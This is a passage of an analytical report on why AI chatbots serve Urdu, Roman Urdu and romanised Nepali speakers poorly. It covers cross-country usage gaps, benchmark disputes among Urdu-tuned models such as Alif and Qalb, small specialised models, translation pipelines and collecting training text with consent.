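Knowledge of English partly reflects schooling, but it also determines how much a bad local-language chatbot matters, since people who read English well can use one in English instead. If poor language support reduces AI use, the gap in AI use should be largest in countries where few people know English. Misra and colleagues didn't test this, and they note that reliable figures on second languages are often missing.

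Assigning one language to each country also produced some odd classifications. Benin is classed as high-resource and Ivory Coast as low-resource, although French is the official language of both. The Democratic Republic of Congo is also classed as high-resource, presumably because of French, although many people there speak it poorly or not at all. India is classed as mid-resource, so all its speakers of smaller languages are in the comparison group. Misra and colleagues found similar or larger gaps when they classified countries in other ways, which is somewhat reassuring.

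Changes over time could provide better evidence, because a country's schooling and income change slowly while AI can improve quickly. The evidence so far is inconclusive. Misra and colleagues found no significant change in the language gap between 2024 and 2025, but their interval included changes of a point or more in either direction.

By early 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in developed countries used generative AI, compared with 15.4% in developing ones, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). The gap had widened by 1.5 points since the second half of 2025. Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026) reports that use rose especially fast in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, and that Microsoft partly credits better AI in Asian languages. Microsoft may be right, but by its own classification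 none of the three countries has a low-resource main language, so their growth is weak evidence about how better AI in Urdu or Punjabi would affect use.

### Who do country averages hide?

A low national average can hide large differences in AI use between groups. If a fifth of a country's people know English well and 40% of them use AI, while only 2.5% of everyone else does, the national figure is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%, almost exactly the average for the low-resource countries. A second country where 10% of each group uses AI would have the same figure. Better support for the local language would probably matter much more in the first country.

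Urdu is Pakistan's official language but only the fourth most commonly spoken, according to CLEAR Global's *Language map of Pakistan* (2023), and Punjabi is the most common first language. Good Urdu support could still leave out people who mainly speak Punjabi, Pashto or Sindhi. In the 2017 census, 68% of men and 50% of women could read and write. A text-only chatbot is of little use to the rest in any language or script.

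Women are also less likely to use AI for reasons unrelated to language. The World Bank reports that women in low- and middle-income countries are 13% less likely than men to own a smartphone. A study that compares only countries can't detect these differences.

### Do people switch to English?

The best data on the languages people choose come from *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026). They analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot in mid-2024. In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally smaller than the share of the population that knows English, but in Asia and Africa it was usually larger.

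People there may have chosen English because the chatbot was worse in their own languages. Daepp and Slaughter found that people rarely used a language other than English until models scored about 65% in it on MMLU-ProX, the translated knowledge test. Above that level, use of the language generally rose with the score.

However, the people who used chatbots in 2024 were probably better educated than those who didn't, and more likely to know English. Schoolwork was the most common use in most countries, especially poor ones. Pakistani high schools and universities teach in a mixture of English and Urdu, so a student with an English assignment might type in English even if the chatbot's Urdu was good.

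The method may also make some languages look rarer than they are. Daepp and Slaughter took at most 250 users from each country, which is sensible for comparing countries but not languages. If half of all the users wrote mainly in English, that would be about 27,000 people, more than a hundred times the number of Urdu writers even if every user from Pakistan wrote in Urdu. But Arabic was also rare, despite being the main language of many countries, so sampling can't fully explain why some languages were rare. Some Roman Urdu may also have been counted as English or Hindi, because language-identification software often confuses it with them.

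If the 65% level is a real threshold, people should now be using Urdu more with AI. Models have improved a lot since 2024, and some recent ones score over 80% in Urdu on an easier version of the same test. Daepp and Slaughter suggest studying how use changes when a company releases a model that is much better in one language. This would be a stronger test than comparing countries, particularly if the company released the model at different times in similar places.

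Bilingual people in Pakistan have had a reason to switch to English. In *Language adaptive artificial intelligence*, an expert rated answers from an older version of ChatGPT to ten common questions about hip replacement. Nine of the ten English answers were satisfactory and needed little clarification, but nine of the ten in Urdu script and nine of the ten in Roman Urdu were unsatisfactory. With only ten questions and one expert, the study can't measure the gap precisely, and it didn't observe what patients do. Switching wouldn't help patients who know little English.

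Most evidence about which script Pakistanis prefer comes from their messages to other people. In the 2009 survey that ProPakistani covered, 17% of people texted in English, more than twice as many used Roman Urdu, and 29% sent no texts. The 30 Lahore students who helped design the menstrual-health chatbot also avoided Urdu script in their messages. But people may write differently to a chatbot, since they don't have to match a friend's habits and can try another language if the first answer is bad. To find out, researchers could ask chatbot users which language and script they try first, whether they switch and why.

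### Is a worse chatbot still worth having?

A chatbot can be worse in Urdu than in English and still make Urdu speakers better off, because the right comparison for them is with whatever help they had before. Whether they gain also depends on how much harm wrong answers do. Let *p* be the share of answers that are useful, *g* the value of a useful answer and *c* the cost of a wrong one:

Average benefit per question = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

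Suppose 90% of answers are useful in English and 70% in Urdu, and a useful answer is worth 1:

| Kind of question | Cost of a wrong answer | Benefit in English | Benefit in Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with homework | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Dose of a medicine | 4 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

For homework, the Urdu chatbot is much better than nothing. It could even help its users more than the English chatbot helps English speakers, if English speakers already have websites and tutors worth 0.6 to them and so gain only 0.25 from the chatbot. For medicine, the Urdu chatbot would do more harm than good, which is why the errors in sorting urgent health messages matter so much.

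Across six studies in five countries, AI tutoring raised test scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, which the World Bank equates to about half a year of schooling in a low- or middle-income country. The Bank warns that published results may overstate the average effect. One of the largest gains, 0.36 standard deviations, was in mathematics in Ghana. Many of the Ghanaian pupils who use Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, had never used technology to learn before, according to Devex's *Why AI can't transform classrooms until it learns local languages*. But Ghana's schools teach largely in English, so such results don't show how well a tutor with weak Urdu would work.

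The World Bank forecasts in *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that AI could help developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments improve power supplies, internet access, skills and institutions. Those conditions are demanding, and the forecast covers AI as a whole. It doesn't estimate what current chatbots do for people who use them in Urdu.

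People also need to be able to judge the advice they get. The World Bank reports that when small businesses in Kenya tried an assistant built on GPT-4, those already doing well improved, but the weaker ones did worse. Language may have had nothing to do with this, but the result suggests that imperfect advice can be risky for people who have no other source to check it against.

The case for an imperfect chatbot is also weaker if it replaces something better. Parents who had nobody to ask about vaccinations may gain from a chatbot that is right most of the time. But when a hospital closes an Urdu helpline because it has bought a chatbot, callers could lose out even if the chatbot's Urdu has improved.

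## What narrows the gap?

No single remedy works for every task. The best general models now answer Urdu exam questions far better than models tuned for Urdu. Small models trained for one task have often beaten general models at it, though most of those comparisons involve general models from 2023 or 2024. Translating messages into English first can help, but some meaning gets lost.

### Training a general model on more Urdu

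The most direct remedy is to continue pretraining an open-weight model on Urdu text, then fine-tune it on Urdu instructions paired with good answers. Many teams reduce the computing resources needed by using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a smaller set of added ones. The model can still lose some of its earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, so developers often include some English text in the training data.

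*UrduLLaMA 1.0* (2025) describes an early model trained on 128 million tokens of Urdu. In *Instruction-Tuned Urdu LLMs*, Tahir, Shams and colleagues (2026) trained its successor, UrduLLaMA 1.1, on 800 million tokens and 432,000 instructions. On their own test of 14 subject areas, graded by GPT-5 Nano, the new model averaged 65.3, compared with 50.7 for the Llama model they started from. Native-speaking linguists also preferred the new model, rating it 3.51 out of 5 compared with 2.61. Their ratings are better evidence of improvement than GPT-5 Nano's grades.

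Tahir and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model similar training, and its score rose from 38.8 to 61.2, almost equal to the 62.7 of Llama 3.3 70B, a general model more than 20 times as large. Llama 3.3 70B leads the 8-billion-parameter Llama by more than 23 points on UrduMMLU, the exam test from Tabassum and colleagues, but by only 12 on the new test. The new test therefore probably depends less on broad knowledge and more on something else, such as fluent Urdu or the expected style of answer.

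Two other teams report even larger gains. *Alif* (Shafique, Mehreen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 200,000 Urdu Wikipedia articles and then on 105,339 examples, about a fifth of them in English and roughly half written by GPT-4o. Renting the computer for 39 hours cost about $64, not counting GPT-4o's fees or the people who corrected its output. *Qalb* (Hassan, Ahmed and Awais, 2026) used much more text: 1.84 billion tokens of Urdu from news sites, literature, government documents and social media, plus 140 million tokens of English. The team then fine-tuned its model on Alif's Urdu instructions.

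Both models did extremely well on Alif's own test and badly on tests from other projects:

| Test | Scoring | Llama 3.1 8B | Alif | Qalb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alif's test, seven tasks | Grades from GPT-4o | 45.7 | 87.1 | 90.3 |
| School maths, Alif's translation | Grades from GPT-4o | 52.1 | 72.2 | |
| School maths, UrduBench | Correct answers | 62.8 | 30.4 | 17.6 |
| Harder maths, UrduBench | Correct answers | 22.4 | 10.6 | 6.0 |
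| Common sense, UrduBench | Correct answers | 52.8 | 51.3 | 38.4 |
| UrduMMLU, English instructions | Correct answers | 43.4 | 34.6 | 34.8 |
| UrduMMLU, Urdu instructions | Correct answers | 43.9 | 28.6 | 31.5 |

The two school maths tests are translations of the same 250 problems, and both studies have the same lead author, Muhammad Ali Shafique. Yet Alif beats Llama by 20 points on one test and trails it by 32 on the other.

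### Why do the tests disagree?

Answer format explains part of the conflict. With Urdu instructions, UrduMMLU's scoring program couldn't read 11.3% of Qalb's answers and 12.6% of Alif's, and counted them as wrong. Leaving those answers out raises Qalb's score to about 35.6% and Alif's to 32.7%, which removes about a third of Qalb's gap with Llama and a quarter of Alif's. With English instructions, nearly every answer was readable, but both models were almost nine points behind Llama.

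Format may matter more in maths. On UrduBench, Alif's score rose from 30.4% to 43.6% when the prompt included solved examples, while Llama's fell to 54.4% and Qalb's to 7.6%. The examples may have shown Alif how to present its answers.

The models' starting point is another likely cause. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in two versions, a plain one that only predicts text and an "Instruct" one that Meta had also trained to follow instructions. Alif and Qalb both started from the plain version. Adeeba and colleagues also list it as Alif's base, and although Hassan and colleagues sometimes call the Instruct version their base, their training setup names the plain one. Alif and Qalb therefore missed Meta's instruction training and had only a small set of examples to replace it. UrduBench compares them with the Instruct version, and UrduMMLU probably does too. Tahir and colleagues avoided this problem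 by starting UrduLLaMA 1.1 from the Instruct version, but neither test includes that model, so we can't tell how much it helped.

Alif seems to be missing some general knowledge. On MMLU, an English test of general knowledge, it scored 61.8% and Llama Instruct scored 68.0%, with the biggest gap in the humanities. Alif did slightly better than Llama Instruct on three English tests of common sense and school science. Proving that the Urdu training erased knowledge would require a score for the plain Llama model, which could have been lower than the Instruct version's.

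The Urdu text also did not give Qalb an advantage in Urdu subjects. Its training data included literary archives, but with English instructions it scored 30.1% in the humanities section of UrduMMLU, where Llama scored 36.5%. Qalb may have trained on too little text to learn many facts, since it used 1.97 billion tokens and Meta had pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion, more than 7,000 times as many.

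The biggest cause is probably the choice of test. Alif's test questions came from the same method as its training examples, in which GPT-4o writes new tasks modelled on earlier ones. GPT-4o then graded the answers against reference answers. This gives an advantage to a model trained on GPT-4o's answers, because it has learned what the grader's own answers look like.

The grading also gives credit for more than correctness. GPT-4o gave each answer up to ten points for relevance, correctness, clarity and formatting, and the final score is the model's points divided by the reference answer's. If a neat but wrong maths solution gets 6 points and the reference gets 9, the model scores 67%, while the same solution would score zero on UrduBench.

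Llama was also at a disadvantage because the team prompted both models in the Alpaca format, which they had used to train Alif, while Meta had trained Llama Instruct with a different one. Hassan and colleagues then reused the same seven Llama scores, so Qalb's 45-point lead over Llama isn't independent confirmation. They did have native speakers check the grades, and the speakers agreed with GPT-4o more than 85% of the time. This suggests the grades for individual answers were reasonable, but checking grades can't correct for familiar questions or an unsuitable prompt.

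Gemma 2 9B, a general model from Google, averaged 85.8 on the four tasks of Alif's test for which it has scores, close to Alif's 87.2 on the same tasks. But on UrduMMLU with Urdu instructions, it scored 56.9%, twice Alif's score. Alif and Qalb may well produce better Urdu than Llama, but their high scores on Alif's test are poor evidence of greater knowledge or better reasoning.

### Small models for a single task

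A model that only has to sort posts into categories can be much smaller than a chatbot. In 2021, Khalid and colleagues tried three ways to build one for Roman Urdu, all based on BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained a BERT model from scratch, continued training multilingual BERT, and continued training English BERT. The last method, which produced RUBERT, improved performance most. English BERT had already been trained on the English words that people mix into Roman Urdu, while multilingual BERT had been trained on Urdu mostly in its native script.

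RUBERT is now mainly of historical interest, but small specialised models are still competitive. *Generalists vs. Specialists* compares GPT-4 Turbo, a leading general model of its time, with models fine-tuned separately for each of 14 tasks. These are the results for five of the tasks, as macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories equally:

| Task in Urdu | GPT-4 Turbo, best prompt | Best fine-tuned model |
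|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Abusive posts | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Topics of news headlines | 76.1 | 84.7 |
| Sarcastic tweets | 69.2 | 84.4 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 64.0 | 90.9 |

The fine-tuned models also did better at summarising, paraphrasing, transliterating and translating. Among the 13 tasks with automatic scores, GPT-4 Turbo did better only at answering questions about a passage, scoring 72.8 compared with 70.4. This is an exception to the summary's claim that specialised models "consistently" did better.

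Some of the smaller model's advantage comes from learning a dataset's conventions. Fine-tuning on about 20,000 labelled tweets teaches it what those particular annotators counted as sarcasm, while GPT-4 Turbo was given six examples at most. This helps an organisation that wants its own rules applied consistently. But it doesn't mean the smaller model is better at Urdu in general, and the advantage may disappear on tweets from another source.

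In *DunbaaBERT*, Maab, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) trained three small Urdu models from scratch on 17 gigabytes of Urdu-script text, going over it about 150 times. One of the models scored 97.0% on UrBLiMP, the test of telling good Urdu grammar from bad, compared with 97.4% for GPT-4o and 75.5% for multilingual BERT. The comparison with GPT-4o is inexact because DunbaaBERT's answer was whichever sentence it assigned a higher probability, while GPT-4o answered a prompt.

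DunbaaBERT's best F1 for detecting abusive posts was 94.1, about five points above the published scores for GPT-4. That lead is uncertain, partly because the test set may have had only 171 posts, a size that fits all the accuracies in the study and would give a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The results also depend heavily on the setup. XLM-R large, a multilingual model, scored 83.6 in this study but 90.9 in *Generalists vs. Specialists*, on what appears to be nearly the same collection of posts.

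GPT-4 Turbo, a general model, scored higher than the best DunbaaBERT model on Urdu film reviews. It scored 94.9 on a sample of the reviews in 2024, and the DunbaaBERT model scored 90.7 on the same collection in 2026. The reviews are machine translations of English ones, which may have helped GPT-4 Turbo.

These comparisons still use versions of GPT-4, so they don't clearly show whether newer general models would overturn the 2024 result. Current models would probably do much better at recognising names and sarcasm, but they might still lose where labels follow arbitrary conventions, as GPT-4o did when it labelled parts of speech in Roman Urdu. The best way to find out would be to rerun the 2024 tests with current models, ideally on posts that couldn't have been in their training data.

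A platform can also run a small specialised classifier on its own computers, processing millions of posts cheaply without sending them to another company. The main obstacle for Roman Urdu is a shortage of text. DunbaaBERT's corpus probably contains well over a billion words, while RUBERT's has 54.6 million.

### Teaching a small model to write romanised Nepali

People who type in Latin letters may want replies in Latin letters, which classifiers can't write. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* cites a Nepali chatbot for sexual and reproductive health whose users wrote 61% of their questions in romanised Nepali, 23% in native script and 16% in English.

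The study, from November 2026, fine-tuned three open-weight models with two to three billion parameters. The researchers used a program to rewrite Nepali instructions and answers, originally translated from English, in Latin letters. They trained on 9,000 examples, used 500 to choose the best version of each model and tested on 1,000. They trained each model three times with different random settings, because a single run can do well by chance. Each run fitted on one older graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory because they used a version of LoRA that stores the original model in compressed form.

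One of their measures was bits per byte, which shows how well a model predicts the reference answers:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ P(token) ÷ length of the text in bytes

Unlike perplexity per token, this allows a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers, because the length in bytes is the same for all of them. For a 100-byte answer, 0.78 bits per byte means that the model needs 78 bits to encode it, and 2.23 means that it needs 223. Lower is better. The table gives the averages after fine-tuning, together with a larger Llama model that the researchers trained for comparison:

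| Model | Bits per byte before | Bits per byte after | chrF++ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.23 | 0.78 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.37 | 0.82 | 30.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.42 | 0.84 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.03 | 0.73 | 31.2 |

Fine-tuning made every model much better at predicting romanised Nepali. It also nearly eliminated answers in English, which had made up 54% to 92% of the output. Some of the gain on chrF++, which measures overlap with the reference, may only reflect this switch of language, because the prompts given to the original models didn't specify romanised Nepali. Prompts that did would have given a fairer baseline.

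The larger Llama model scored only 0.7 points higher than the smaller one on chrF++. This is encouraging for people with cheap computers, but no Nepali speaker rated the answers. A fluent but wrong answer could score about as well as a correct one, because even the best models' answers had little overlap with the references.

The training text also differs from what people type. Every word had only one spelling, and the program merged some letters, so "pani" stood for both "also" and "water". Such merged spellings made up 14% of the words in a separate sample of Nepali text. The models' replies may therefore look odd to people who type Nepali. The same method should work for Roman Urdu, but it would be better to train on several common spellings of each word, which helped a lot in language identification.

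### Translating into English first

A cheaper idea is to leave the model alone and change the text. A program can translate the user's message into English, have a model answer it in English and translate the answer back. This helps only if the model is better in English by more than the translation loses. Ignoring lucky guesses, translation pays off when

*s* × accuracy in English > accuracy in Urdu

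where *s* is the share of questions whose meaning survives translation. In the medical test from Faheem and colleagues, GPT-5-Nano scored 80.8% in English and 74.6% in Roman Urdu, so *s* would have to be above 92%. For Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 45.6% and 34.5%, 76% would be enough. Translation therefore makes most sense for weak models, provided that a better program does the translating.

In Khullar and colleagues' test on urgent health messages, translation raised GPT-4o's score, but by less than half as much as converting the messages into native script. Conversion keeps the original words, so less meaning can be lost. A service can also use either step only for messages on which the model's confidence is low.

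A small translation error can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In the Nepali study, a question about why chloroplasts are found in plant cells "and not animal cells" was translated from English into Nepali and back, and became a question about "plant cells and animal cells". Idioms, insults and patients' everyday expressions for medical problems can also be mistranslated.

The choice of translation program makes a big difference. When Shafique and colleagues built UrduBench, native speakers often picked one of four programs' translations as the final version. Of 1,853 such choices, 85% were for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 4% for Meta's NLLB. The programs were translating from English into Urdu, as a service needs to do for its replies.

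In the customer-service example with 100,000 chats a month, using GPT-4o directly in Urdu costs $996. If GPT-4o also translates every message and reply, the bill rises to about $2,500, because the model has to write everything twice. If the cheaper GPT-5 mini does the translating, the total is about $940, slightly less than direct use. That total leaves out any charge for GPT-5 mini's reasoning, which could easily wipe out the saving. Users would also have to wait for three steps instead of one.

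### Collecting new text with consent

Nearly all of these remedies would work better with more text, but most existing collections come from scraping. Hassan and colleagues, for example, built Qalb's corpus by scraping websites. Scraping can't reach private Roman Urdu messages, so researchers need people's cooperation to collect them.

Mozilla's Common Voice collects speech from volunteers on a large scale. They contribute sentences and record themselves reading them aloud, and anyone can reuse the results. The romanised Nepali study took 1,146 sentences from Common Voice's Nepali collection. Common Voice also accepts Urdu, and its recordings could help people who can't read. But volunteers read prepared sentences in native script, so the recordings don't show how people spell Urdu in Latin letters.

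The WhatsApp groups that Furqan and colleagues set up are closer to what Roman Urdu needs, but they supplied only part of one collection. Gathering everyday messages with consent, on the scale of RUBERT's 3 million sentences, would be a major advance.

Paying people to write or donate messages is another option, and it may cost less than buying posts from X. Alif hired 20 of 98 applicants to correct Urdu text and paid them 1,000 rupees an hour, four times Pakistan's minimum wage. If a contributor at this rate supplied 60 messages an hour, a collection of 20,000 messages, about the size of the largest labelled sets, would take 333 hours and cost 333,000 rupees, or roughly $1,200. Three million messages would cost about $180,000, so paying contributors works much better for test sets and fine-tuning than for pretraining.

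Such messages would still differ from spontaneous ones, because people write more carefully when they know someone will read the result. Asking people to donate old messages would reduce this problem, but the others in each chat would have to agree too, and someone would have to remove names and phone numbers before sharing the text.

### Will larger general models close the gap anyway?

There is a strong case for waiting for better general models. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 90.5% on UrduMMLU, nearly three times Qalb's score. Even Gemma 3 4B, a general model with half of Qalb's parameters, scored 45.0%. A team could easily have spent months adapting an 8-billion-parameter model, only to find that a newer general model was better with no extra effort.

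However, size alone doesn't explain this progress. On UrduBench, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model both averaged 44.9%. Adeeba and colleagues note that the Gemma models were trained on text in 140 languages. This may matter more than the number of parameters. When a general model gets better at Urdu, it has probably been trained on more or better Urdu text. The companies that build these models therefore depend on local text too, even if they don't collect it themselves.

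Progress is also uneven, and most leading models are still weak on Urdu literature. Tabassum and colleagues recommend more training on Urdu from schools and literature. Qalb's results show that adding such text to a small model isn't enough by itself, but it might be more useful in the original pretraining of a large one.

Local testing is harder to replace than local training. A company can improve its model's Roman Urdu without meaning to, but nobody will know how well the model handles the language until Urdu speakers write the questions and judge the answers. Alif's results show that the tests also have to come from someone other than the model's developers.

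For a hospital or school that needs a chatbot now, it probably makes sense to start with a strong general model and test it on a few hundred real messages before training anything. If the model misreads them, converting the script takes little extra work and is a reasonable next step. Fine-tuning a small model makes more sense for a narrow task with plenty of labelled examples, or when messages can't be sent outside the organisation.
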